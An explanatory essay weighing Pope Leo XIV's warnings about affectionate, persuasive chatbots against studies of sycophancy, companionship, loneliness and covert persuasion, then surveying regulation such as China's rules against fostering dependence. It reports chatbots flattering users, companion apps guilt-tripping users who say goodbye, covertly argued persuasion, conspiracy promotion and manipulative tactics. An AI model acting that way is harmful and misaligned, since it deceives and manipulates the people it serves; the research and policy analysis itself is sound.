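There is little evidence on whether newer models flatter people less. The newest model that Cheng and colleagues tested was GPT-5, whose main versions OpenAI removed from ChatGPT on the same day as GPT-4o. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist tried five ways of getting ChatGPT to flatter and came away less alarmed than the users who complain about it, but five informal attempts can't settle the question. The new settings, which let people adjust the chatbot's tone, may not solve the problem, because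 in the experiments agreement made people surer they were right, whatever the tone.

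## Do chatbots shape people's emotions and opinions without their noticing?

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the census. In it, 33% said they had used AI for companionship, social contact or emotional support in the past year, with 8% doing so every week and 4% every day. Most used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%), and only 5% used a product designed for companionship, so Leo XIV was right not to confine his warning to companion apps. However, everyone surveyed had agreed to take part in an experiment with chatbots, so the share of all adults who use AI this way may be somewhat lower.

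Estimates of how many teenagers use AI companions depend on the question asked. Kirk and colleagues cite reports that as many as 70% of American teenagers use AI for companionship. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a research review, cites a survey of 1,060 teenagers in which 12% had used AI companions for emotional or mental health support. The higher figure may include many who tried a chatbot character once and lost interest.

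Companionship looks much rarer in records of actual use. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite an analysis of more than 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which only 1.9% of messages concerned relationships or personal reflection, compared with 23.9% for writing and 28.8% for practical guidance. They also cite research on Anthropic's Claude and another ChatGPT analysis by Phang and colleagues as evidence that social conversation makes up a small share of use.

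The surveys and the records are compatible because the surveys count people, while the records count messages. Someone who sends 49 messages about recipes and spreadsheets and one about her divorce has turned to a chatbot for support, but in only 2% of her messages.

### Why heavy users may be lonelier

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. By the end, the people who had used it most were lonelier, spent less time with others and depended more on the chatbot.

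Participants chose how long to talk to the chatbot, so loneliness may have led them to talk more, rather than the chatbot making them lonely. Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which helps but cannot account for what happened later. For example, a man whose partner leaves him in the second week may well talk to ChatGPT more and feel lonelier, without one causing the other.

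A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to treatments at random. If the groups are large enough, they start out much alike, even in ways nobody measured. The treatment then probably caused any later difference that is too big to be luck.

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned people to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to a more expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. They did not randomise the amount of use. In the revised version of the paper, neither assignment had a significant effect on loneliness, time with people, dependence or problematic use. The first version, from March 2025, had reported some benefits from the voices, so older accounts of the study may differ.

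That first version also reports that people with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. A livelier manner may therefore keep people talking a little longer. But the trial had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show whether using one is better or worse than using none. Five or six minutes a day is also far less than the use that worries people most.

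### Mood after a chat

Kirk and colleagues followed their survey with a more direct test of affection. They made five versions of one language model, Llama 3.1, ranging from cold and formal to very friendly. They identified a pattern in the model's internal numbers that goes with seeking a relationship, and added or subtracted some of it while the model was generating replies. The friendlier versions joked, expressed feelings, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the user.

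Each of the 2,028 people talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Researchers randomly assigned which version they got, whether they discussed personal matters or British politics, and whether the model could draw on their earlier chats.

People felt better after talking to the friendly versions than to the cold ones, by an average of 2.5 percentage points, though the difference shrank over the month. The friendly versions were also 11 points more engaging at first, but only 4 points more by the twentieth session, partly because people had tired of the friendliness and partly because they had grown to like the cold versions more.

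Leo is therefore right that a chatbot's affection can influence how people feel, but "architects of our emotional states" overstates an effect of 2.5 points. The trial by Zhao and colleagues doesn't suggest a large effect on mood either. They paid one group of ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for two weeks and another to give them up for a day, and found no significant difference between the groups' emotional states.

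### Loneliness over weeks

Julian De Freitas, whose team documented the manipulative farewells on companion apps, has also published evidence in the apps' favour. With other colleagues, he found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness for a while, in single sessions and over a week, because people felt heard. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, talking to a companion helped more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or talking to a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a human stranger.

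The same review describes an experiment in which texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly beforehand, which gave them an advantage, and it is unclear whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations. The review also reports a six-week study in which college students' well-being improved more if researchers gave them a wellness chatbot than if they got none.

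Affection did not seem to provide lasting relief. After four weeks, people who had talked to Kirk and colleagues' friendly chatbots were no better or worse off than people who had talked to the cold ones, in emotional health or on a combined measure of loneliness and social connection. Discussing personal matters left people in slightly worse emotional health than discussing politics did.

The people who confided in a chatbot may have missed a benefit rather than been harmed. Kirk and colleagues also followed another 1,506 people who had just one conversation. Compared with them, the people who talked politics for a month improved, while those who talked about their personal lives stayed about the same. This comparison is less reliable than the others because people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or a month of them.

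Zhao and colleagues provide the best recent evidence on how general assistants affect loneliness. They studied 625 Americans who already used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, using a browser extension to block 36 AI services for either two weeks or one day. Over the two weeks, the people blocked for the whole period became less lonely than the others by about 0.1 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, that would move the average person from 50th to about 46th place in a group of 100, ranked from least to most lonely.

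The effect is small, but it was still there two weeks later, when people could use AI again. The difference was then 0.16 standard deviations among the 442 people who answered.

One reason for caution is that all participants knew whether they had given up AI for one day or two weeks, and may have expected two weeks without it to do them good. Also, about 26% of the one-day group dropped out, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although Zhao and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for this. Nearly a fifth of those who finished the two weeks had not fully kept to the rules.

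These studies can all be right. A lonely person may feel better after each chat with a companion chatbot, while a busy person may become slightly lonelier over several months because she has stopped asking other people for anything.

### Emotional dependence

The friendly versions in Kirk and colleagues' trial had a clearer effect on attachment than on health. On a 100-point scale, people who used them were 6 points sadder when their conversations ended and felt 10 points more connected and understood. They also became more eager to seek AI companionship in future. Sadness at parting increased every week in all groups, but faster with the friendly versions. Much of the increase came in the last week, when people were about to lose access.

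At the end, 44% said goodbye to the chatbot, though on average this did not differ between the friendly and cold versions.

Kirk and colleagues were most concerned about people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less, a pattern familiar from addiction. They found it in 23% of participants. They estimated that one extra person showed this pattern for every 23 who talked to a friendly version rather than a cold one, and one extra person for every 11 among those who also discussed personal matters. They do not claim that these people were addicted, and a month of short conversations could hardly show that.

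Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to a moderately friendly model, about halfway between the unmodified model and the friendliest version, which put some people off. They also rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and the typical 2025 model was not far below that level of friendliness. This complicates Leo's phrase "excessively 'affectionate'", because the level of affection that creates the most attachment may not seem excessive to users, so a developer who removed only the gushing language might make a chatbot more attractive.

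### Time with other people

Leo's deeper fear is that chatbots will replace human company. Zhao and colleagues found some evidence of this, but for chatbots that people mainly used for work and errands.

The people who gave up AI for two weeks reported more in-person contact and more social support. They also met more people each day, and the difference grew over the two weeks. They did not work noticeably less. In their written comments, 42% reported little or no change in their social lives, but about 8% mentioned turning to other people for help or company they would otherwise have sought from AI. Some asked relatives for recipes or tried out ideas on colleagues.

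Only 3% of the conversations these people shared concerned relationships or personal reflection, and 84% of participants said productivity was their most frequent use. Affection probably wasn't what kept them from other people. The other half of Leo's warning, that chatbots are always within reach, fits these figures much better. For example, a woman who asks ChatGPT how long to boil an egg might otherwise have called her mother and talked for half an hour.

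Zhao and colleagues took away the whole assistant, so they did not test availability separately. They also found that people with older ChatGPT accounts became less lonely when they stopped using it, but heavy daily users benefited no more than lighter ones. This suggests that habits matter, though people who signed up early may differ in other ways.

The evidence on companions is weaker because it comes from people who chose to use them. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being, and that less contact with other people helped explain this. The finding fits Leo's argument closely, but it does not establish that companions cause the harm, since people who are drifting away from their friends may take up a companion for that reason.

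Flattery from chatbots may also make dealing with other people seem harder. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2026 study led by Lujain Ibrahim, who also led the research on warm models and accuracy. It found that sycophantic AI made human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time. Leo fears something similar from a world of mirrors.

### Children and people in crisis

Leo singles out "the most vulnerable", but the trials provide little information about them. In Fang and colleagues' study, participants tended to become more dependent on the chatbot if they were older, had used companion apps before, trusted the chatbot more or saw it as a friend. Those with a stronger tendency to become attached to others tended to end up lonelier. But these were exploratory findings about traits that people brought with them, and the researchers say the findings need testing.

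The participants in these trials were adults, with an average age of 40 in Fang and colleagues' trial, and a 14-year-old may not respond the same way. The surveys of teenagers measure how many use companions, but not how the companions affect them.

The evidence on people in crisis is conflicting and does not come from trials of this kind. Kirk and colleagues cite both research suggesting that chatbots may reduce suicidal thinking and lawsuits over young users' deaths, the best known of which is Sewell Setzer's. Some of this uncertainty will remain because researchers could not ethically assign suicidal teenagers at random to a possessive chatbot.

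Small average effects do not rule out rare but serious harm. Suppose a chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000. A trial with 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no such case, yet 500 million users would include 50,000. The trials are therefore reassuring about the typical adult, but a parent can't conclude from them that a particular child is safe.

### Persuading people openly

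Leo's other main claim is that chatbots are "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Leo seems to mean something closer to manipulation, but many of the strongest results concern open argument.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a text conversation about a British policy issue, AI moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than the canvassers did. In a separate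 experiment in which people could give away a £1 bonus, AI raised donations to Save the Children by about 21 pence a person, while the canvassers raised them by 7 pence.

The AI was more persuasive than the human debaters mainly because it produced more material. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation closely predicted how much people's opinions changed, and did so better than the number of accurate claims.

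The advantage seems to come more from tirelessly supplying information than from affection. Human persuaders who said they relied on stories, shared values or sympathetic listening did no better than those who relied on facts.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) had found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month, so the loss is probably gradual.

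### Persuading people in ordinary chats

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, came much closer to testing what Leo describes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

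Eight weeks of hidden argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, and the single open conversation moved it by 21.

This does not contradict Hackenburg and colleagues. Their participants had agreed to discuss a policy, and typically spent 14 minutes with a chatbot whose only task was to change their minds. Someone using a chatbot for her own purposes may hardly mention economic policy in eight weeks, and the chatbot cannot make her discuss it. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger. In their own study, a single open conversation was very persuasive, so the small effect of hidden argument can't be explained by participants being unwilling to change their minds about the policy.

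Joshua Kalla, one of the three, also co-wrote *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026), which found in surveys of 19,145 people that chatbots were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Kalla therefore found a large effect when people had to listen and a tiny one when they didn't, so the contrast isn't between researchers who believe in chatbot persuasion and those who doubt it.

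Other experiments tested chatbots that had not been told to persuade anyone. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), an ordinary informational conversation with a politically slanted model had no detectable effect on people's opinions, while a model told to argue for one side had a large effect. In the voice experiment in *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), however, even a chatbot told not to push either side shifted opinions compared with a control group, especially among people who initially disagreed with it. Telling a chatbot to be neutral may not remove all of its influence.

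The result from Velez and colleagues is good evidence about hidden political persuasion, but it offers little reassurance about personal decisions. Their chatbot had little effect, probably because the policy seldom came up, whereas a user thinking of leaving her husband may raise the subject every night. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on flattery, a single conversation about a real quarrel made people less willing to apologise. A chatbot that consistently took one side in a marriage would have far more opportunity to influence its user than the one Velez and colleagues tested. A long trial of that kind of influence would test Leo's warning better than any experiment on economic policy.

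### Do people notice?

People can know that a chatbot is arguing with them and still not notice how it does so. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, people's sense that the chatbot had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate. They also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a chatbot that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of chatbot changed people's beliefs, but people trusted AI more after talking to the one that promoted the conspiracy, and rated that chatbot as more informative and collaborative. Later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to provide only accurate information greatly weakened it.

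Pointing out a chatbot's manipulative tactics also helps people resist them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a chatbot used such tactics to push people towards a negative belief. People moved 15.3 points towards it on a 100-point scale without warnings, but only 3.3 points when the interface pointed out the tactics as they occurred. Much of the influence may therefore have depended on people not recognising it, although constant warnings would probably make anyone suspicious of whatever the chatbot said.

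A plain warning can also reduce a chatbot's influence, up to a point. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had a chatbot try to correct a mistaken belief about economic policy. Telling some of the 2,144 participants that the chatbot was biased against their political party made it 28% less persuasive. Distrust of chatbots therefore helps protect people from being misled, but it also makes their mistaken beliefs harder to correct.

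Emotional influence is harder to call hidden. Participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial reported sadness at parting from the chatbot, so they had noticed the feeling, but they may not have known what produced it. For example, friendliness alone made people think the chatbot knew more about them, even when it had no access to earlier chats.

After a month with the friendly versions, participants were also more inclined to think that AI systems really are conscious, by about 5 points, though most still thought they were not. A single conversation had no such effect. Every group used the same underlying model, and only its manner differed, so participants had not encountered better arguments. This is probably the best experimental support for Leo's claim that imitated feelings are deceptive.

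### Is personalisation what persuades?

Leo attributes chatbots' persuasive power to personalisation. If he means that a chatbot adapts its replies during a conversation, some evidence supports him. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed message written by the same AI. But a conversation can also contain more information, and they found that the amount of information explained most of the differences they measured.

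If Leo means that chatbots influence people by using personal information about them, the evidence is mostly against him. Experiments suggest that tailoring a political message to its reader makes it little more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues' AI outperformed the experts with a general strategy of providing information. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot memory of earlier chats did little to increase attachment, though it made the chatbot seem slightly more like a friend.

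Leo may also be thinking of companies that retrain their models on users' reactions, but none of these experiments tested whether a chatbot became more persuasive over successive rounds of retraining.

### Which of Leo's claims hold up?

Two of the Pope's claims concern fake accounts on social media, which these trials do not test. Simon mentions research in which AI passes for human in long conversations. This research makes it plausible that people have trouble recognising automated accounts, but it doesn't show that recognising them is getting harder.

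It is also unclear how much such accounts affect public debate. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI to talk to voters. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for real-world effects of the persuasive power seen in experiments and found none. Such effects may still exist, since a successful covert campaign would be hard to spot.

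| Leo's claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People find it harder and harder to recognise automated accounts | Partly supported | AI can pass for human, but the trend needs repeated tests |
| Such accounts sway public debate and personal choices | Unsupported | Campaigns reportedly use AI, but Tadepalli found no sign of large effects |
| Chatbots are effective persuaders | Supported | They beat expert humans in text conversations |
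| They persuade people covertly | Partly supported | People miss false claims and manipulative tactics, but hidden political argument had little effect in daily use |
| Personalisation makes them persuasive | Unsupported | The amount of information explains more |
| Imitated feelings mislead users | Partly supported | A friendly manner made people readier to believe that AI is conscious |
| They mislead vulnerable people most | Untested | The trials did not compare vulnerable people with others on this |
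| Affectionate chatbots shape people's emotions | Partly supported | The effect on mood was small and faded, but attachment grew |
| Affection and constant availability do this together | Untested | No trial here varied both |
| Users do not notice the emotional influence | Untested | People reported their feelings, but not whether they knew the cause |
| Chatbots occupy a place in people's intimate lives | Supported for a minority | A third of British adults in the survey had used AI for company or support |
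| They displace human company | Partly supported | People saw more of others without AI, but most had used it for practical tasks |

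## What did he ask governments and companies to do?

Leo XIV discusses regulating attachment in only one sentence of the January message, in the paragraph on "national legislators and supranational regulators". In the official English, the sentence begins, "Appropriate regulation can protect individuals from forming emotional attachments to chatbots". The rest of it is about limiting false, manipulative or misleading content.

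Leo describes what suitable rules can achieve but leaves lawmakers to work out which rules are suitable. The protection covers people in general, not only minors, since the Italian says *le persone* ("people") and nothing nearby narrows it. The sentence is therefore very broad and very hard to turn into law.

### One sentence in five languages

In the Italian text, regulation can *tutelare le persone da un legame emotivo con i chatbot*, "protect people from an emotional bond with chatbots". The French and Polish versions in the Vatican bulletin are close to this, but the English translator added "forming". The German translator went furthest, writing that suitable rules can prevent people from building emotional bonds with chatbots at all.

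Under the German wording, a law fails whenever someone grows fond of a chatbot. The Italian verb allows a more modest aim. Governments could limit what a company may do with a person's bond with a chatbot, much as they protect people from debt by capping interest rates and banning threats, without stopping them from borrowing. The Italian could also cover people who are already attached, such as the ChatGPT users who grieved for GPT-4o, whereas the English "forming" leaves them out.

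Read literally, Leo's phrase "from an emotional bond" means that the bond itself is the danger, which fits his belief that there can be no real relationship without alterity, the presence of someone other than oneself. He may, more modestly, have meant only the harm such a bond can do.

The English version also changes how firmly he addresses developers and lawmakers. In Italian he uses the same verb, *è chiesta* ("is asked"), for what he wants from both. In English, developers "are invited" to be transparent, while responsibility is "required" of lawmakers. The Italian doesn't support the conclusion an English reader could easily draw, that Leo makes polite suggestions to the industry and demands of the state.

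### What he asked of companies and schools

Leo asks the heads of online platforms not to let profit be the only guide to their business strategy, though he accepts that it will be one. This is a weak test because any company can name some other aim.

His request to developers is more useful. He asks them to be open about their design principles and moderation systems (the rules and filters that control what a model may produce) so that users can give informed consent. Users of an affectionate chatbot would need to know, for example, that the company trains the model on their approval, which can make it flatter them. A statement that the company values empathy would not be enough. OpenAI explained this about GPT-4o in 2025, but only after an update had gone wrong, and users need the information beforehand to give consent.

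Leo tells media companies that the fight for "a few extra seconds of attention" must not override their professional values. He doesn't apply the phrase to companion apps that try to delay a user's goodbye, though it would suit them. In the same paragraph he asks for clear labels on content that AI has generated or altered. The request covers articles, pictures and recordings. One could extend it to require chatbots to say that they are machines, though most users already know that.

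He wants schools to give lessons in media, information and AI at every level. Pupils should learn to treat AI systems as tools, check the sources those systems provide, protect their own data and find out how to complain. He also wants people to understand the psychological mechanisms involved and how AI companies make money. A teenager who knows that a companion app earns more from longer use may read a message like "Don't go yet" differently, although there is little evidence that knowledge alone prevents attachment. He also says families, communities and associations should develop their own practical criteria.

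### What he added later in the year

The encyclical is more specific. In paragraph 106, Leo calls for "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users" and politicians who don't give up their responsibility. In paragraph 142, he asks for age limits and for providers to be liable for the harm their products do. In paragraph 170, he wants action against designs that exploit people's weaknesses. This last request is closest to the chatbot warning because both concern how companies make a product, as the word *resi* ("made") in the Italian warning shows.

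He still leaves the legal mechanisms to others, and *Regulating AI Companions* (2026), in The Regulatory Review, summarises some that scholars have proposed. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero wants judges to apply product liability law, so that users could sue over a defective design or a missing warning. Carolyn Wheeler would have the US Food and Drug Administration regulate therapy chatbots as medical devices. Chinmayi Sharma proposes licensing AI engineers, with professional discipline for those who build harmful systems. Gordon-Tapiero's proposal is the closest to paragraph 142, but Leo's words don't rule out the other two.

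On 21 August 2026, Leo XIV addressed lawmakers from the International Catholic Legislators Network. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting* (Leo XIV, 2026), he told them that their task was to guide innovation wisely and not to hinder it. He said good legislation should "protect users from exploitation", preserve privacy, ensure transparency and make sure that new technologies strengthen democratic institutions. He did not mention chatbots or repeat the request to protect people from emotional attachment.

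He came closer to the subject of affectionate chatbots when he spoke about families. He called the family the "first school of humanity", where people learn "trust before calculation", and said that AI must never be allowed to erode it. AI might do this, he said, by "reducing persons and relationships to data and simulations". This recalls the January heading about simulating relationships, and a companion chatbot is an obvious example. He also spoke of content that "distorts desire" in young minds, which could include sexualised chatbots but sounds more like pornography or social media. He asked for general policies to strengthen marriage and families and to support parents in educating their children.

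Christopher Hale, who founded the newsletter Letters from Leo, sees the speech as repeating the encyclical more than taking a new position. "No one reads a 200-page encyclical," he told Gioino (2026), in *Pope Leo XIV on AI's new 'form of domination'*. That seems right, since Leo cites the encyclical throughout. But his choice of what to repeat is informative, because he talked about exploitation to the people who could write the law he had called for in January.

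He returned to the subject of responsibility on 30 October, when he met AI scientists at the Vatican. According to Catholic Culture's *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI’s development*, he told them that machines are tools, not persons, and that granting them legal personhood could leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity". For someone harmed by a companion chatbot, a lawsuit against the character would be worthless if the company could use the character's legal status to avoid liability. He also said that many of the ethical principles are already known, but that the institutions to put them into practice, particularly international ones, are missing.

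### Should the state protect adults from a bond they choose?

New York State's Office for the Aging gives free AI companions to older people to make them less lonely. It started with a pilot of 900 devices and then made the programme permanent, with $700,000 in the state budget, according to Huntington's *AI Companions and Family Law*. Users have reported good experiences. A government that took Leo's sentence literally would have to protect these people from the companions the office gave them.

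Asia Times describes China as intervening directly to prevent addiction to chatbots, and the United States as mostly trusting informed users to manage their own relationships with them.

*The case for treating adults as adults*, from the American free-speech group FIRE, responds to lawsuits over psychological distress that adults allegedly suffered after long conversations with ChatGPT. FIRE argues that if the suits succeed, developers will have to remove anything that might upset their most vulnerable users, and every adult will be treated as if on suicide watch. It sees a chatbot as a tool for expression, says users decide what to ask and what to do with the answer, and argues that adulthood includes "the freedom to err". FIRE adds that American courts have traditionally not held speakers liable when their words distress a willing audience, and that earlier panics, such as the one over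 Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about an alien invasion, proved unfounded.

The constitutional part of this argument applies only in the United States, but the moral part applies anywhere. The state lets people fall in love with unsuitable partners. If a widow may give her savings to a charming neighbour, it would be strange to forbid her from growing attached to a program that costs her a small subscription.

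FIRE's historical comparisons are less convincing. Welles did not know who was listening, and he could not change the play when one listener reached for the dial. A companion chatbot can respond to the person who is about to leave. De Freitas and colleagues note that this raises questions of consent, because the apps kept people talking after they meant to stop. A user who says goodbye has already chosen to leave, so a rule against making her feel guilty for it would protect her autonomy.

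Users disagree about who is in charge. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of people in romantic relationships with AI, found that they generally saw the relationship as driven by the user, who controls the prompts and settings. Some thought their emotional dependence reversed this. One woman recalled her companion telling her that autonomy had always been on its side, "because you cannot truly leave me". A language model can easily produce such a line, so it isn't evidence that the companion had power over her, but it matters whether she believed it.

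Clare Huntington, a professor at Columbia Law School, makes the fullest case for intervening. The Minnesota Law Review has since published her article as *AI Companions and the Lessons of Family Law*. She argues that the law can reach close relationships. Family law already supports some of them and intervenes in others, chiefly where one party abuses power over the other. She argues that attachment makes people vulnerable in the same way with a chatbot, and that the power belongs to the company that designs it. The company keeps that power if companions are left unregulated, so leaving them unregulated is not neutral.

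She acknowledges a gap in her comparison, since family law does not regulate friendship and many companion chatbots resemble friends more than spouses. She answers that the state's interest in good relationships and in preventing harmful ones still applies, whatever the chatbot resembles. A better answer may be that no company adjusts what an ordinary friend says.

For adults, Huntington thinks light measures may be appropriate, such as warning labels or a message with sources of help when someone mentions self-harm. For minors, she would consider age limits and designs that make a chatbot seem less human. Megan Garcia suggested in her lawsuit that a chatbot could avoid the word "I" and that the app could leave out the dots that imitate typing. Huntington also distinguishes informal support from paid expertise. The law lets anyone ask a friend for advice about depression but requires a therapist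 to have a licence, and she would apply the same distinction to chatbots that companies market as therapy.

Emotional abuse is more difficult. Only a minority of American states explicitly recognise it between human partners, partly because it is hard to define and prove. It might be easier to prove with a chatbot, since companies appear to keep records of what it writes. But some users choose a "possessive boyfriend" character. Huntington accepts that an adult might choose one and suggests that regulators could deny minors the option.

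The law can avoid most of the conflict between autonomy and protection by restricting what companies do and leaving users' choices alone. A government can let people love whom they choose and still ban chatbots from manipulating users who say goodbye, require companies to be honest about how they train their chatbots, and make accounts easy to delete.

That does not deal with the adult who knows how her chatbot works, enjoys its company and has become attached to it without being tricked. Her case may be common, since Kirk and colleagues found that people became most attached to a moderately friendly model. Leo's sentence, read literally, would affect her even though a ban on guilt trips and gushing would not, and the argument from autonomy seems stronger here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on the effects of companions mixed. That is too little to justify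 overriding a competent adult's judgment about her own life, though it may justify warning her.

Lawmakers could also vary the rules with the risk. *Frictionless Love* (2026), an analysis of 248,830 Reddit posts about AI companions, found that signs of behavioural addiction differed with the companion's role, and recommends stricter requirements for high-risk roles such as romantic partner. People who post about their companions are not typical users, and a general assistant can take on a romantic role that its maker never advertised. Still, such rules would not burden the woman with the recipe chatbot.

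### Who should decide?

Under the Catholic principle of subsidiarity, decisions belong at the most local level competent to make them. A larger body, such as a state, should help a smaller one, such as a family, with what it cannot manage alone, and should not take over the rest. In August, Leo XIV named subsidiarity among the criteria for judging technology and said that oversight can operate at local, national and international levels. He did not explain how the principle applies to affectionate chatbots, so what follows is an inference.

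The closest person competent to judge whom or what an adult talks to is normally that adult, while for a child it is the parents. But parents can only decide about things they can see and control. Sewell Setzer's parents checked his phone and still did not know what he was involved in. Huntington says in Columbia Law School's *Professor Clare Huntington ’96 on AI Companions* that many children understand the technology better than their parents do, and that no parent can work out alone which mental health apps are safe and effective.

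A family cannot change how a company trains its model, but the company can, so it has the first duty to act. If it doesn't, the state is the next body with enough power to make it. International rules become necessary where a company can escape national ones by operating from abroad. At each step, the higher level does only what the lower one cannot. This principle supports rules on design, testing and liability, and help for parents and schools, but it counts against a general ban on companion chatbots for adults.

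However, subsidiarity depends on competence, and parents' lack of expertise doesn't mean that a parliament has it. Few legislators could explain what a reward signal is, for example. This is a good reason for the independent oversight that Leo asks for in paragraph 106, provided the overseers can examine the models directly instead of relying on what companies tell them.

### Criteria for judging a law

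Leo never drew up a checklist. His requests and the most reasonable inferences from them give these criteria:

- The law protects people from emotional attachment to chatbots, as well as from false or manipulative content. These are his words, from January.
- It covers adults. This is an inference from "people", since he sets no age.
- It covers general assistants as well as companion apps. This is also an inference, because he writes about chatbots based on large language models without distinguishing between them.
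- It acts against designs that exploit users' weaknesses. He asks for this in paragraph 170. Counting excessive affection and manipulative farewells among such designs is an inference.
- It makes developers explain their design principles and moderation clearly enough for users to give informed consent. The request is his, but he addressed it to developers, and making it a legal duty is an inference.
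- It sets age limits and holds providers liable. He asks for both in paragraph 142.
- It provides for independent oversight. These are his words, from paragraph 106.
- It requires clear labels on AI-generated content. He asks for the labels in January, in the paragraph for media companies, and a legal requirement is an inference.
- It leaves informed adults free to use a companion chatbot. This is an inference from subsidiarity and from his remark about consent, and the German translation of his sentence on regulation points the other way.

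## Do present laws do what he asked?

Present laws do only part of what Leo XIV asked. Of the main rules on companion chatbots, China's come closest to his sentence on regulation, because they forbid companies from fostering emotional dependence in users of any age. New York will ban simulated relationships and flattery from 1 January 2027, but only for users under 18. Most other American rules require companies to tell users they are talking to a machine and to prepare for users who mention suicide. The European Union bans some kinds of manipulation, though only where serious harm is likely.

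| Rules | Whom they protect | Main duties | In force | Who enforces them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Everyone | No harmful manipulation; disclosure that it is AI | Bans from February 2025, disclosure from August 2026 | Mainly national authorities |
| New York, Article 47 | All users | Suicide protocol; notice at the start and every three hours | 5 November 2025 | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | All users, with extra duties towards known minors | Suicide protocol; disclosure; break reminders for minors | 1 January 2026 | Injured users, by suing |
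| China's interim measures | All users, with extra duties towards minors and older people | No fostering of dependence; reminders; easy exit; crisis intervention | 15 July 2026 | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies |
| New York, Article 48 | Minors | No simulated relationships or flattery; age checks | 1 January 2027 | Attorney general |

### China's rule against dependence

China's internet regulator published draft rules on 27 December 2025, four weeks before Leo's January message, and issued the final rules with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026. According to City-Yuwa's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a law firm's complete Japanese translation, Article 8 forbids companies to pander excessively to users, causing emotional dependence or addiction and damaging their real relationships. Leo raises the same concerns in much the same order and also uses the word "excessively".

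Article 10 also bars companies from making it a goal of their services to replace social contact, control users' psychology or lead them into dependence. That ban will be hard to enforce, but the article also requires companies to be able to warn users about overdependence and guide them on emotional boundaries.

Article 18 requires companies to interrupt users with two kinds of reminder. When a company finds that a user shows signs of excessive dependence or addiction, it must remind them, in a pop-up window or something equally noticeable, that AI is producing the replies. It must also remind all users to watch the time after every two hours of continuous use. The English summary in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists both reminders under dependent users, but Article 18 applies the two-hour reminder to everyone.

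The rules do not define the signs of dependence. To detect them, a company will presumably have to monitor how often people use its chatbot and what they tell it. It must also collect each user's age and details such as a guardian or emergency contact, and call that person if the user appears to be in mortal danger. This could save lives, but it also gives the company more access to what Leo calls the sphere of intimacy.

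Article 19 is simpler and probably more useful. When a user asks to leave, whether by closing a window, speaking or typing a keyword, the company must let them leave at once and may not obstruct them by continuing the conversation. The "But before you go" messages that De Freitas and colleagues tested would be hard to reconcile with that rule.

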